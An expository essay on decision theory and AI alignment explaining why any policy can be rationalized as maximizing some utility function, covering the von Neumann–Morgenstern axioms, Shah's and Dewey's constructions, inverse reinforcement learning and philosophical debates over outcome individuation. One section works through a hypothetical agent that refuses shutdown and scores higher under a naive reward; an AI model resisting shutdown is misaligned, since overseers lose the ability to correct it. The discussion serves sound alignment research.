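# Why any behavior can be rationalized as maximizing some utility function

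## Choices, outcomes and utility functions

A utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes. An outcome can be anything that gets a number, such as a basket of groceries, a state of the world, or a whole course of events. An agent maximizes the function if no option open to it scores higher than the one it takes. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers use them to explain what rational choice is, and AI researchers use them to model what a machine will do. But if the function may depend on every detail of what happens, then any behavior maximizes some utility function.

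The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a robot that only twitches as an example of behavior without a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, explains why the robot still perfectly maximizes a utility function. The function assigns 1 to whatever consequences the robot's actual twitches have and 0 to any consequences that other twitches might have had. Any other pattern of twitches would also have got the top score, because the function would have assigned 1 to the consequences of that pattern instead. Maximizing this function is different from having twitching as a goal, since a robot built to twitch for as long as possible would have reason to protect its power supply, and this one just twitches. The function also doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch, because one has to see the twitch before writing the function down.

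To *rationalize* a behavior is to exhibit a utility function that the behavior maximizes, without claiming that the agent contains or consults that function. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Shah was not the first to observe that this is always possible. Whether the observation is a mere trick or a real difficulty depends on what people mean when they say that an agent maximizes utility, and stating that precisely requires some formal definitions.

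### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists start with a preference relation rather than with numbers. The relation records, for pairs of options, whether the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. If the agent ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them; if the ranking holds in only one direction, the preference is strict.

Suppose an agent can compare any two options, and its comparisons never run in a circle. If there are finitely many options, one can rank them from worst to best and number them so that more preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the result an ordinal utility function. It represents only the order of the options, so one cannot do much arithmetic with it. For example, suppose four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. A coin flip between the options with utilities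 2 and 4 averages 3, while a coin flip between the other two averages 2.5. Replacing 5 with 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin flip now has the higher average.

To get numbers that can be averaged, decision theorists use lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale between the other two, we find the chance of Cardiff that makes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative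 sizes of the gaps stay the same.

This calculation values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_{x} p(x)\,u(x)$$

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to value lotteries this way. They derived the averaging rule from four conditions on preferences between lotteries, and none of the conditions refers to utility.

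### The four axioms

*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with no view on some pair therefore violates completeness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indifference from having no view: a person may be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but unable to compare justice with mercy.

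*Transitivity* means that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The usual defense is that people with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with, though this argument depends on further assumptions.

*Independence* means that an outcome two gambles share with equal probability should not affect which gamble a person prefers. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This should hold however the coin is weighted.

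People often violate independence, and the best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version there are 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing otherwise, and here many of the same people go for the $2,500. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. If these people maximize expected utility, the first choice implies

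$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$$

and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both.

*Continuity* means that if the agent ranks A above B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small. People accept a small risk even of death when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. But an agent could break the axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a catastrophe so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. One number per outcome is not enough to represent such an agent's preferences. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms can still be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers and comparing the lists entry by entry, as in a dictionary.

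By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

### The outcome set is an input

The theorem doesn't determine what the outcomes are, so whoever applies it has to supply them. This is easy to miss in a textbook, but *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the theorem in the proof checker Lean 4, where every assumption has to appear in the code. The outcome set is a parameter and can be any non-empty finite set; Li's example is a car, cash and a vacation. Li also assumes that one can always determine whether two outcomes are the same or different. This is hard to dispute for a car and a pile of cash, but open to dispute for "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have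 had $2,400 for certain". If those are two different outcomes, the inequalities above no longer contradict each other, because the nothing in the first choice and the nothing in the second can have different utilities.

So the Allais choices refute expected utility only if one defines outcomes as sums of money. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over how finely one may describe outcomes, and the theorem doesn't settle the dispute, since it holds either way. In practice, authors define outcomes quite differently. EconPort's introductory *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* allows them to be anything, including money, goods and events. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defense of the axioms, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) equates outcomes with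 the entire sequence of actions and observations that an agent has exchanged with its environment, because the agent has no other information about outcomes.

### States, histories and policies

A *state* is a snapshot of the world at one moment, without the path that led to it. A *history* is the full sequence so far of the agent's observations, the world's states and the agent's actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. For example, the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* lists part of a policy for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The vacuum cleaner sucks if it sees that square A is dirty, moves right if it sees that A is clean, and so on for longer and longer sequences of observations.

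Suppose the twitching robot now acts for three steps. At each step it jerks its arm left or right, and a spring then pulls the arm back to the middle. If the jerks leave no other trace, the final state is the same whatever the robot did. But there are eight possible histories, such as left-left-left and left-left-right. A utility function over final states has to give all eight the same number, while one over histories can give left-right-left a 1 and the other seven a 0.

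A policy specifies the robot's first jerk, its second jerk after each of the two possible first ones, and its third after each of the four possible pairs. That makes seven entries, each with two options, so there are 128 possible policies. The history of a single run shows only three of the seven entries, and sixteen different policies would have produced left-right-left. Watching one run is therefore not enough to identify the policy, but the wiring diagram may reveal it, including what the robot would have done after jerks that never occurred.

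If the motor sometimes jams, a policy gives each possible history a probability instead of leading to one definite history. Choosing a policy then means choosing a lottery whose prizes are histories. Bowling and colleagues state the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for preferences over probability distributions on histories. The axioms are identical to those for lotteries over apples and chocolate.

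### Weighted sums and tradeoff weights

At the other extreme from whole histories, one can describe outcomes by a few *features*: measurable properties that someone lists before seeing any choices, and that are the only things allowed to distinguish one outcome from another. With two features, the simplest utility function is a weighted sum,

$$u = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. Let $f_1$ be the salary in dollars and $f_2$ the rank, from 1 for assistant to 3 for full professor, and score each contract by $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$ with $w_1 = 1$. If $w_2 = 700$, the contracts score 7,100, 6,900 and 6,700, so the full professorship ranks highest. If $w_2 = 300$, they score 5,900, 6,100 and 6,300, so the assistant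 professorship ranks highest.

The *tradeoff weight* is how much of one feature an agent gives up for a unit of the other, as inferred from its choices. Here it is $w_2/w_1$, in dollars of salary per step of rank. Only the ratio affects choices, since doubling both weights changes no ranking. A few choices will usually only narrow the ratio to a range. For example, somebody who takes the full professorship shows that they value a step in rank at $500 or more, but the value could be $501 or $5,000. The candidate in the book prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full professor. No pair of weights produces this cycle, and neither does any other function of salary and rank.

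A weighted sum is a much stronger assumption than "some function of the features", because it makes the exchange rate the same everywhere. A candidate for whom the step to associate professor is worth $300 and the step to full professor $900 can still rank every contract by a single number, but has no single tradeoff weight for rank. (These weights are also not the ones in an expected utility. Probabilities weight different outcomes by how likely they are, while $w_1$ and $w_2$ weight different properties of one outcome.)

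### Two readings of "utility"

The utility that an agent is said to maximize can be either a quantity inside the agent that causes its choices (the mental reading) or a set of numbers that summarizes those choices, as a fitted curve summarizes data (the behavioral reading). Bentham and Mill thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain, while people who hold a mental view today more often think of it as strength of desire. The two readings are close to what the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls realism and constructivism about utility. However, constructivism in Thoma's sense takes utility to summarize preferences, which need not be choices. Many economists identify the two, while most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices.

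An example from Thoma shows how the mental and behavioral readings of utility differ. A woman wonders whether to spend a year living on a boat, which she thinks has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 to her if it is and 20 if it isn't, and staying in her home town is worth 100. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 110, so she should go. If she stays, then on the mental reading she has failed to maximize expected utility, because the numbers describe how strongly she desires each outcome, whatever she does. On the behavioral reading she hasn't failed, because her staying is evidence that the numbers were wrong, and some other numbers will fit her choice. Thoma notes that for a constructivist the advice to maximize expected utility has almost no use, because people who obey the axioms already do it and people who violate them have no utility function to maximize.

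The vacuity problem concerns the behavioral reading. On that reading, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that faces a choice will end up doing one thing or another. Transitivity can fail only if the same outcome appears in more than one choice, and a sufficiently detailed description of outcomes ensures that none does. The mental reading avoids the problem because its claims can be false. If the twitching robot turns out to contain a timer wired to a motor, then it is false that a desire for this exact pattern of twitches drives it, but its behavior still maximizes some utility function, as it would with any other wiring.

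## How any policy can be written as maximizing a utility function

The construction that Shah gave in 2018 starts from an agent's complete policy. For every possible history $h$, one knows the action $\pi(h)$ that the agent would take next. The utility function scores each action $a$ after each history $h$,

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the utility of a whole run is the sum of the scores along it.

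Suppose every run lasts $T$ steps. No step scores more than 1, so no run can total more than $T$. However the world responds, the policy specifies an action for the resulting history, so an agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. Its total is $T$, the highest possible, so it maximizes $U$. An agent that departs from the policy even once totals at most $T-1$, because it can't make up the lost point at another step.

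This proof doesn't depend on how the world responds. If the twitching robot's motor sometimes jams, the robot still scores $T$ on every run as long as it sends the commands its policy prescribes, so its expected utility is $T$ whatever the probability of a jam. The proof also works for runs that never end, provided later points count for less. If each point is worth 90 percent of the one before, following the policy forever earns a total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and any departure brings the total below 10.

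If the three-step robot's policy is "jerk left first, then always the opposite way from last time", the history left-right-left scores 3. Left-left-right scores 2 because only the second jerk breaks the policy. After two lefts the policy prescribes a right, so the third jerk follows it. Of the other six histories, two score 2, three score 1, and right-right-right scores 0.

### Earlier versions

Shah pointed to an earlier version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to make the total large. That total is in effect the program's utility. Leike and colleagues propose to learn the reward function from a user's feedback, and they wanted to show that a suitable one exists. They let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent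 behaves as the user intends, and they reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. If $H$ isn't empty, an agent that collects as much reward as possible will behave as intended. They add that this leaves practical questions open, such as whether a learned model could represent the function and how much data it would need. The same construction rationalizes a particular policy if $H$ contains exactly the histories that policy can produce.

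Daniel Dewey had already run into a similar function in a 2011 draft of *Learning what to value*. Dewey wanted to show that all agents that maximize a utility function over their interaction history share some characteristic pattern of behavior. They share none, because every agent maximizes some such function. For any given agent, Dewey's function assigns 1 to an interaction history if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Unlike Shah's function, it gives no partial credit.

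### Runs that can end early

Partial credit causes trouble when an agent's actions affect how long the run lasts, as one of Leike's co-authors pointed out in a comment on Shah's post. Suppose the policy is to work at step 1 and shut down at step 2. An agent that follows it scores 2, and the run ends. An agent that works at step 1 but refuses to shut down at step 2 scores 1 and then 0, but keeps running. The policy prescribes an action for every possible history, including those in which the agent should have shut down and didn't. Suppose it prescribes work in all of those. If the second agent then works for eight more steps, it totals $1+0+8=9$, so the function that was supposed to make the policy optimal ranks it well below disobedience.

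The proof fails here because it assumes that every run lasts $T$ steps. Missing a point still lowers the score by 1, but it can now lengthen the run and let the agent score more points later. How many more depends on what the policy prescribes in situations that an obedient agent never reaches. If the policy also prescribed shutting down after a refusal, the disobedient agent could get only $1+0+1=2$, the same score as the obedient agent.

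The repair is to give nothing after the first deviation, as Dewey's function does and as membership in $H$ does. To see that this works, compare two agents up to the moment when one of them first departs from the policy. Their scores so far are equal. The agent that stays on the policy gets at least one more point, and the other gets none, however long it goes on. (Shah replied that the original argument had assumed runs without an end.)

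Another repair, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is to give 0 for every action that the policy might take and −1 for every other action. A longer run then can't help the disobedient agent, because no step can earn more than 0. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the cruder method of rewarding what the policy does at each step heavily enough to outweigh everything that could come later. In the shutdown case, raising the score for shutting down from 1 to 9 is enough.

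| How the function scores a run | Works, then shuts down | Works, refuses, works eight more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step on the policy | 2 | 9 |
| 1 for each step until the first deviation, then 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 for each deviation | 0 | −1 |
| 1 for each step on the policy, but 9 for shutting down at step 2 | 10 | 9 |

### Winning and tying

A much simpler function, which assigns 0 to every outcome, also rationalizes any behavior, because no option ever scores higher than the one the agent takes. A utility function *strictly* rationalizes a behavior if the behavior scores higher than every alternative, and *weakly* rationalizes it if the behavior ties for best. A constant function weakly rationalizes every behavior, but it strictly rationalizes none if the agent has more than one option.

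The constant function is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behavior a reward function that could have produced it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and noted that zero reward everywhere is always among them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly". Strict rationalization, which requires the observed policy to be the only optimal one, excludes the constant function but doesn't help much. Any function that passes this test still passes when divided by a million, which makes it almost constant. Where rewards may depend on actions, Shah's function also passes, though it needs the repair if runs can end early. Strict rationalization therefore doesn't rule out any deterministic policy.

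The alternating policy is one of sixteen that produce left-right-left, and all sixteen get the top score of 3. To single out one policy, we must require it to be the uniquely best way to continue after every possible history, including histories it would never produce. The repaired function fails this test because after a first jerk to the right, every continuation scores 0. The function with penalties passes because after any history, following the policy adds no further penalty, while deviating from it adds at least 1. So a utility function can strictly rationalize an entire policy, including the entries that are never used.

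### Policies that randomize

This works only if the policy is deterministic. Suppose that at its last step the robot jerks left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the two resulting histories have utilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, the expected utility is

$$0.7\,u_L+0.3\,u_R$$

If $u_L$ is larger, the robot would do better by always jerking left, and if $u_R$ is larger, by always jerking right. The mixture is optimal only if $u_L=u_R$, in which case every other mixture is also optimal, as is always jerking left or always jerking right. Similarly, the expected utility of a whole policy that randomizes is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Expected utility can therefore rationalize a randomizing policy only weakly, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

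The function with penalties does about as well as possible here. Skalse and colleagues assign 0 to every action that the policy takes with some probability, however small, so the policy ties with every other policy that avoids the same actions. The function does not depend on the size of those probabilities, so a robot that jerks left 99 times in 100 gets the same utility function as one that decides by tossing a fair coin.

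We can avoid this problem by counting the coin's landing among the robot's observations. The policy is then "left after heads, right after tails", which is deterministic, and a utility function over these longer histories can make it uniquely best. We can also change what the agent maximizes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that maximize expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability more evenly over the available actions. For a single choice with a bonus of weight 1, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, so rewards of $\ln 0.7$ for left and $\ln 0.3$ for right make the 70–30 mixture uniquely best. But this agent no longer maximizes the expected utility of its history, because the bonus also depends on the probabilities of the actions it didn't take.

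### Why the axioms don't block the construction

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exclude circular preferences, but a policy that looks circular can still satisfy them if outcomes are defined as whole histories. Suppose the dean from the first section offers the same candidate two contracts at a time. The candidate chooses full professor over associate on Monday, associate over assistant on Tuesday, and assistant over full on Wednesday. If the outcomes are contracts, these choices violate transitivity. If the outcomes are histories, the three days produce one of eight possible histories, and a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven rationalizes the candidate's behavior. The full professorship turned down on Wednesday is a different outcome from the one taken on Monday because it comes after two days of other choices.

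Histories form a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The branches never rejoin, because each choice becomes part of the history that follows it. Each branch is therefore an option at only one fork, so the agent never meets the repeated outcomes that a violation of transitivity requires.

The independence axiom also no longer constrains choices, because an apple picked from a bowl and an apple won on a coin flip come at the end of different histories. Even people who make the Allais choices maximize expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to every history in which they first take the certain $2,400 and then the gamble on $2,500, and 0 to every other history. This function depends only on their choices, not on which ticket is drawn or how much money they receive.

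This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that ranked all lotteries over histories by the expected value of one of these functions would satisfy all four axioms and make the observed choices. Philosophers also split outcomes more finely to defend the axioms against apparent violations, though they usually try to justify where they split them.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

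A reviewer of Shah's post objected that the argument works less well once one specifies a system's full counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. For software, this is often easy to find out by running the program on different inputs. Shah agreed that the hypothesis of utility maximization is not vacuous if one has the counterfactual behavior, but didn't think this mattered much for the post's original purpose, which was to examine how much one can conclude about an AI system by assuming only that it is intelligent or coherent.

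Taken literally, Shah's concession goes too far. A policy already specifies counterfactual behavior, and the function with penalties strictly rationalizes any deterministic policy. Filling in more of the policy adds forks to the tree, but it doesn't make any two forks offer a choice between the same things. Knowing the whole policy isn't enough to identify the reward either. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) takes as given an agent's policy over histories of states and tries to infer a reward machine, a device with a finite number of nodes that lets rewards depend on the past. Several machines can make the same policy optimal, so the problem is still ill-posed.

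Counterfactual behavior restores content only if the same outcomes can recur in different choices, as they do in the following example. Suppose that the robot jerks once, left or right, and a lamp then lights up red or green. The four possible histories are left-red, left-green, right-red and right-green. The robot has a table of its predictions of which color follows each jerk. An engineer edits the table, runs the robot from the same starting point each time, and records what it does.

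| Color predicted after left | Color predicted after right | The robot jerks | What this implies if the choice is uniquely best |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | left | left-red beats right-red |
| green | red | right | right-red beats left-green |
| green | green | left | left-green beats right-green |
| red | green | right | right-green beats left-red |

The last column forms a circle when read downward, so no assignment of numbers to the four histories makes all four choices uniquely best, even though the outcomes are whole histories. The robot could have responded to the four tables in sixteen ways, and two of them, this one and the one with every choice reversed, produce a circle. So the hypothesis that the robot has a strict preference in every case and maximizes one utility function over these histories rules out only those two.

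The engineer gets this result by changing what the robot expects while keeping the outcomes the same, so left-red must have the same utility in the first row and the last. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that left-red is a different outcome when the robot has a different table inside it. There are then eight outcomes, each appearing in only one choice, and the circle disappears. A constant utility function also saves the hypothesis, though only in the weak sense, by making the robot indifferent between all outcomes. The counterfactual evidence therefore counts against the hypothesis only if we agree not to distinguish outcomes by the robot's table.

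The same thing happens when outcomes are states, since an agent can reach one state by different routes. If it moves to A rather than B from one place, and to B rather than A from another, then no reward function that depends only on the state makes exactly those moves optimal, because the first move would require being in A to be worth more than being in B and the second would require the reverse. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that if a set of policies contains all the optimal policies for some reward function over states, the choices in it imply coherent preferences over lotteries of next states. Inverse reinforcement learning can also exploit recurrence. Cao and colleagues show that, for agents with an entropy bonus, one can recover the reward function up to a constant from behavior in sufficiently different environments, assuming the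 reward is the same in all of them.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* answers the charge that utility maximization is empty. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the important question is whether a system maximizes utility over some specific things, which in their theorem are final states. If arbitrary rewards are also allowed at earlier steps, any policy can again be made optimal. This seems right, and it is compatible with what Shah proved. The dispute is mostly over which of the two claims people mean when they call an agent a utility maximizer.

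### An explanation that contains its own answer

The construction proves that the hypothesis "this agent maximizes some utility function" does not, on its own, rule out any policy. It doesn't follow that a goal explains the robot's twitching as well as a goal explains anything else.

If we know that a program plays chess to win, we can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen, even in a position no one has seen before. Shah's function for the same program doesn't help us predict its move in a new position, just as the twitching robot's function didn't help us predict the next twitch. To write down the function for the three-step robot, we have to copy all seven entries of its policy. One commenter called this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet hole.

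Some readers of Dewey's draft objected that the supposed maximizer chooses its action by simulating the original agent and only then labels that action with a 1, so the label doesn't affect the choice. Others replied that the result is still a utility maximizer and behaves exactly as the original does. Both sides were right. The function exists, which is all the proof needs, but it explains nothing about the agent that the policy didn't already explain. One way to tell a goal from a fitted function is to check whether a short description covers many situations. The goal of winning at chess, for example, fits into one sentence and covers an enormous number of positions.

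## What counts as the same outcome

Shah's construction works because it can treat any two histories as different outcomes, however slightly they differ. Philosophers came across the same freedom while defending transitivity, the axiom that rules out circular preferences. Their standard example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991).

A man called Maurice compares holiday plans two at a time. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. If $\succ$ marks a strict preference, this is

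$$H \succ R \succ M \succ H$$

No numbers for the three plans fit these preferences, because home would have to score higher than itself. But Maurice can explain himself. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives his reasons. Visiting cities bores Maurice, so he would rather stay home than see Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather see Rome than climb. But staying home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly, and he doesn't want to be a coward. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.)

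If this makes sense, then perhaps "home" was never one outcome. Write $H_R$ for staying home having turned down Rome, and $H_M$ for staying home having turned down mountaineering. Maurice's preferences become

$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M$$

and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them perfectly well.

### The emptiness problem

Filipović's investor Herb is harder to sympathize with. Herb wants only the highest return on his money, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat, when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative was Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences can also be ranked without a cycle.

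The trick works on any circle of preferences. Written as a chain, the circle starts and ends with the same option, which is better than its neighbor at one end and worse than its neighbor at the other. If we count these two appearances as different outcomes, the chain no longer returns to where it started. If somebody's preferences contain many circles, we can split every option according to the alternative it was offered against. Three options then become six outcomes, each of which appears in exactly one of the three choices. As with whole histories, no outcome recurs, so no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.

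Broome saw that this makes transitivity an empty requirement. Transitivity normally rules out two of the eight possible patterns of strict preference between three options, the circle and its reverse, but after the split it rules out none. Economists who only want a convenient summary of people's choices may not mind this. It matters much more to anyone who thinks, as many decision theorists do, that being rational means having consistent preferences.

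### Broome's argument

Broome raised the emptiness problem against a view that descends from David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean adds no further requirement, while a moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones.

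In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument that this moderate position is unstable. A slightly condensed version follows.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences look rational, and they are transitive only if "home" is two outcomes.
3. If every difference may split an outcome, transitivity forbids no pattern of choices at all.
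4. So if transitivity is to forbid anything, there must be differences that don't matter. Either they don't make two outcomes out of one, or they do, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between the two.
5. Both restrictions imply that a particular preference, such as Herb's for one kind of Fiat share over the other, is irrational whatever else the person prefers.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept that any preference is irrational in this way.

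The moderate Humean therefore has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Herb's case shows why the two restrictions in step 4 have much the same effect. If the two kinds of Fiat share count as one outcome, his preferences are circular again. They are also circular if the two kinds count as different outcomes but he must be indifferent between them, because he prefers the first kind to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second kind, which he must rank equal to the first.

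Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as different if and only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. He calls a difference that makes such a preference rational a justifier, and says that a difference is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. The rule doesn't let Herb treat a Fiat share as a different outcome depending on what was listed beside it, since the share earns the same return regardless.

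The rule is less clear about Maurice. Filipović thinks it allows the split if staying home would in fact be cowardly, while Mamou thinks it implies that the two ways of staying home are the same outcome. The rule was made for this example, yet two careful readers get opposite answers from it, so their answers probably depend mostly on their opinions about cowardice.

Filipović sharpens the difficulty with a variation that draws on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Suppose that Maurice, if he stayed home, would watch a documentary about mountains. He prefers mountaineering to home because he would feel silly watching mountains on television after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes staying home worse. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two ways of staying home as different, which is what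 the rule was supposed to tell us. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are bad feelings that a particular alternative causes. If it doesn't count, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him.

One could answer that goodness is objective and that Maurice may be wrong about it. Bermúdez objects to that too, according to a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*. If decision theory is about which outcomes are really better, it can assess people's choices but not guide them, because people can't reason directly with objective betterness.

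The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Broome's rule for another reason. Even if rationality requires indifference between x and y, someone could irrationally prefer x. If x and y are by definition the same outcome, the theory cannot describe that preference, let alone criticize it. I think this is a good reason to take the other route in step 4, which is to treat x and y as different outcomes and call the preference between them irrational.

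### Preferences that can never be choices

In 1996, James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean without declaring any single preference irrational. He proposed that transitivity still constrains Maurice after the split, but through preferences Maurice can never act on.

Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, but he can choose between the outcomes in only three of them: $H_R$ and $R$, $R$ and $M$, and $M$ and $H_M$. He can't choose between $H_R$ and $M$, because staying home when mountaineering is on offer is $H_M$. Dreier calls a preference between such outcomes non-practical. Maurice can still have one, since he can imagine staying home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to climbing. He prefers $H_R$ to $R$ and $R$ to $M$, so transitivity requires him to say yes. If he would still rather climb, then his preferences form the cycle $H_R \succ R \succ M \succ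 H_R$, even though "home" has been split into two outcomes.

So a person does violate transitivity if he never noticed that his preferences ran in a circle and has no reason for it when somebody points it out. But the violation shows up only in what he imagines or reports, so two people could make exactly the same choices all their lives, one rationally and the other not. Broome had already said that the moderate Humean must allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", and Dreier's account doesn't change that. Dreier replies that the rationality of an action depends on the preferences behind it, which in turn depend on the person's other preferences, including the non-practical ones.

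Filipović objects that Herb passes the test. Herb dislikes Fiat only when the alternative is Volkswagen, so he may well prefer "Fiat, when the alternative was Renault" to Volkswagen, as transitivity requires. Any circle of choices will pass if the person making them has the right non-practical preferences. This is a serious problem for someone who wants a theory of rationality to count Herb as irrational. A convinced Humean might accept the result, since on that view Herb's dislikes are not open to criticism.

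Mamou thinks the test also fails people it should pass. In his example, Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She would not prefer staying home after turning down Rome to going to the mountains. She therefore fails the test, though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

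But this is the wrong question to ask Mauricette, because the outcome that changes with its alternative is Rome, which is pleasant when the alternative is skiing and makes her homesick when the alternative is home. If we split Rome instead, she prefers Rome without homesickness to skiing, skiing to home, and home to Rome with homesickness, and she has no trouble with the non-practical comparisons. Mamou anticipates something like this reply. He says that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons to establish that they are rational, and that the test still wouldn't explain what the objects of their choices are. The second objection is stronger, because we had to know Mauricette's reasons before we could tell which outcome to split.

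### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou's own defense of the moderate Humean is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Leonard Savage, who wrote one of the theory's founding works, required a description of a decision to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou thinks every application of the theory assumes that this requirement is met. For example, a textbook problem about drawing colored balls for money assumes that the player doesn't also enjoy the colors. If the player does, the problem needs rewriting before anyone can say which choice is rational.

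On this view Maurice has to pick one description of the outcomes. His preferences are irrational if the three plans capture everything he cares about, but rational if he also cares about cowardice, because there are then four outcomes. A separate theory of representation, which nobody has written yet, should determine which descriptions are acceptable, and decision theory applies once the description is settled. The moderate Humean's claim that only consistency matters is about decision theory, so a moderate Humean can accept limits on how people describe outcomes. Step 6 of Broome's argument is therefore false.

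Mamou wants to separate the stages so that we can tell a bad decision from a bad description. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The two choices are the same if only the number of survivors matters, but different if people care whether they are "saving" someone or "letting someone die". We can't tell which is true from the subjects' answers alone.

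It might seem that a better decision theory could avoid the issue. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the things people value are propositions, and the value of a vague proposition is an average over the more precise ones it covers. If $C$ is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward,

$$V(H) = P(C \mid H)\,V(H \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not } C \mid H)\,V(H \text{ and not } C)$$

Suppose home without cowardice has a value of 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and home with cowardice 1. If cowardice is as likely as not, plain "home" is worth 2.5. If Maurice evaluated plain "home" each time, he would rank Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, so his preferences would not be circular. But he knows which alternative he is turning down, so he never evaluates plain "home". As Mamou says, Jeffrey's theory doesn't specify which proposition Maurice is considering.

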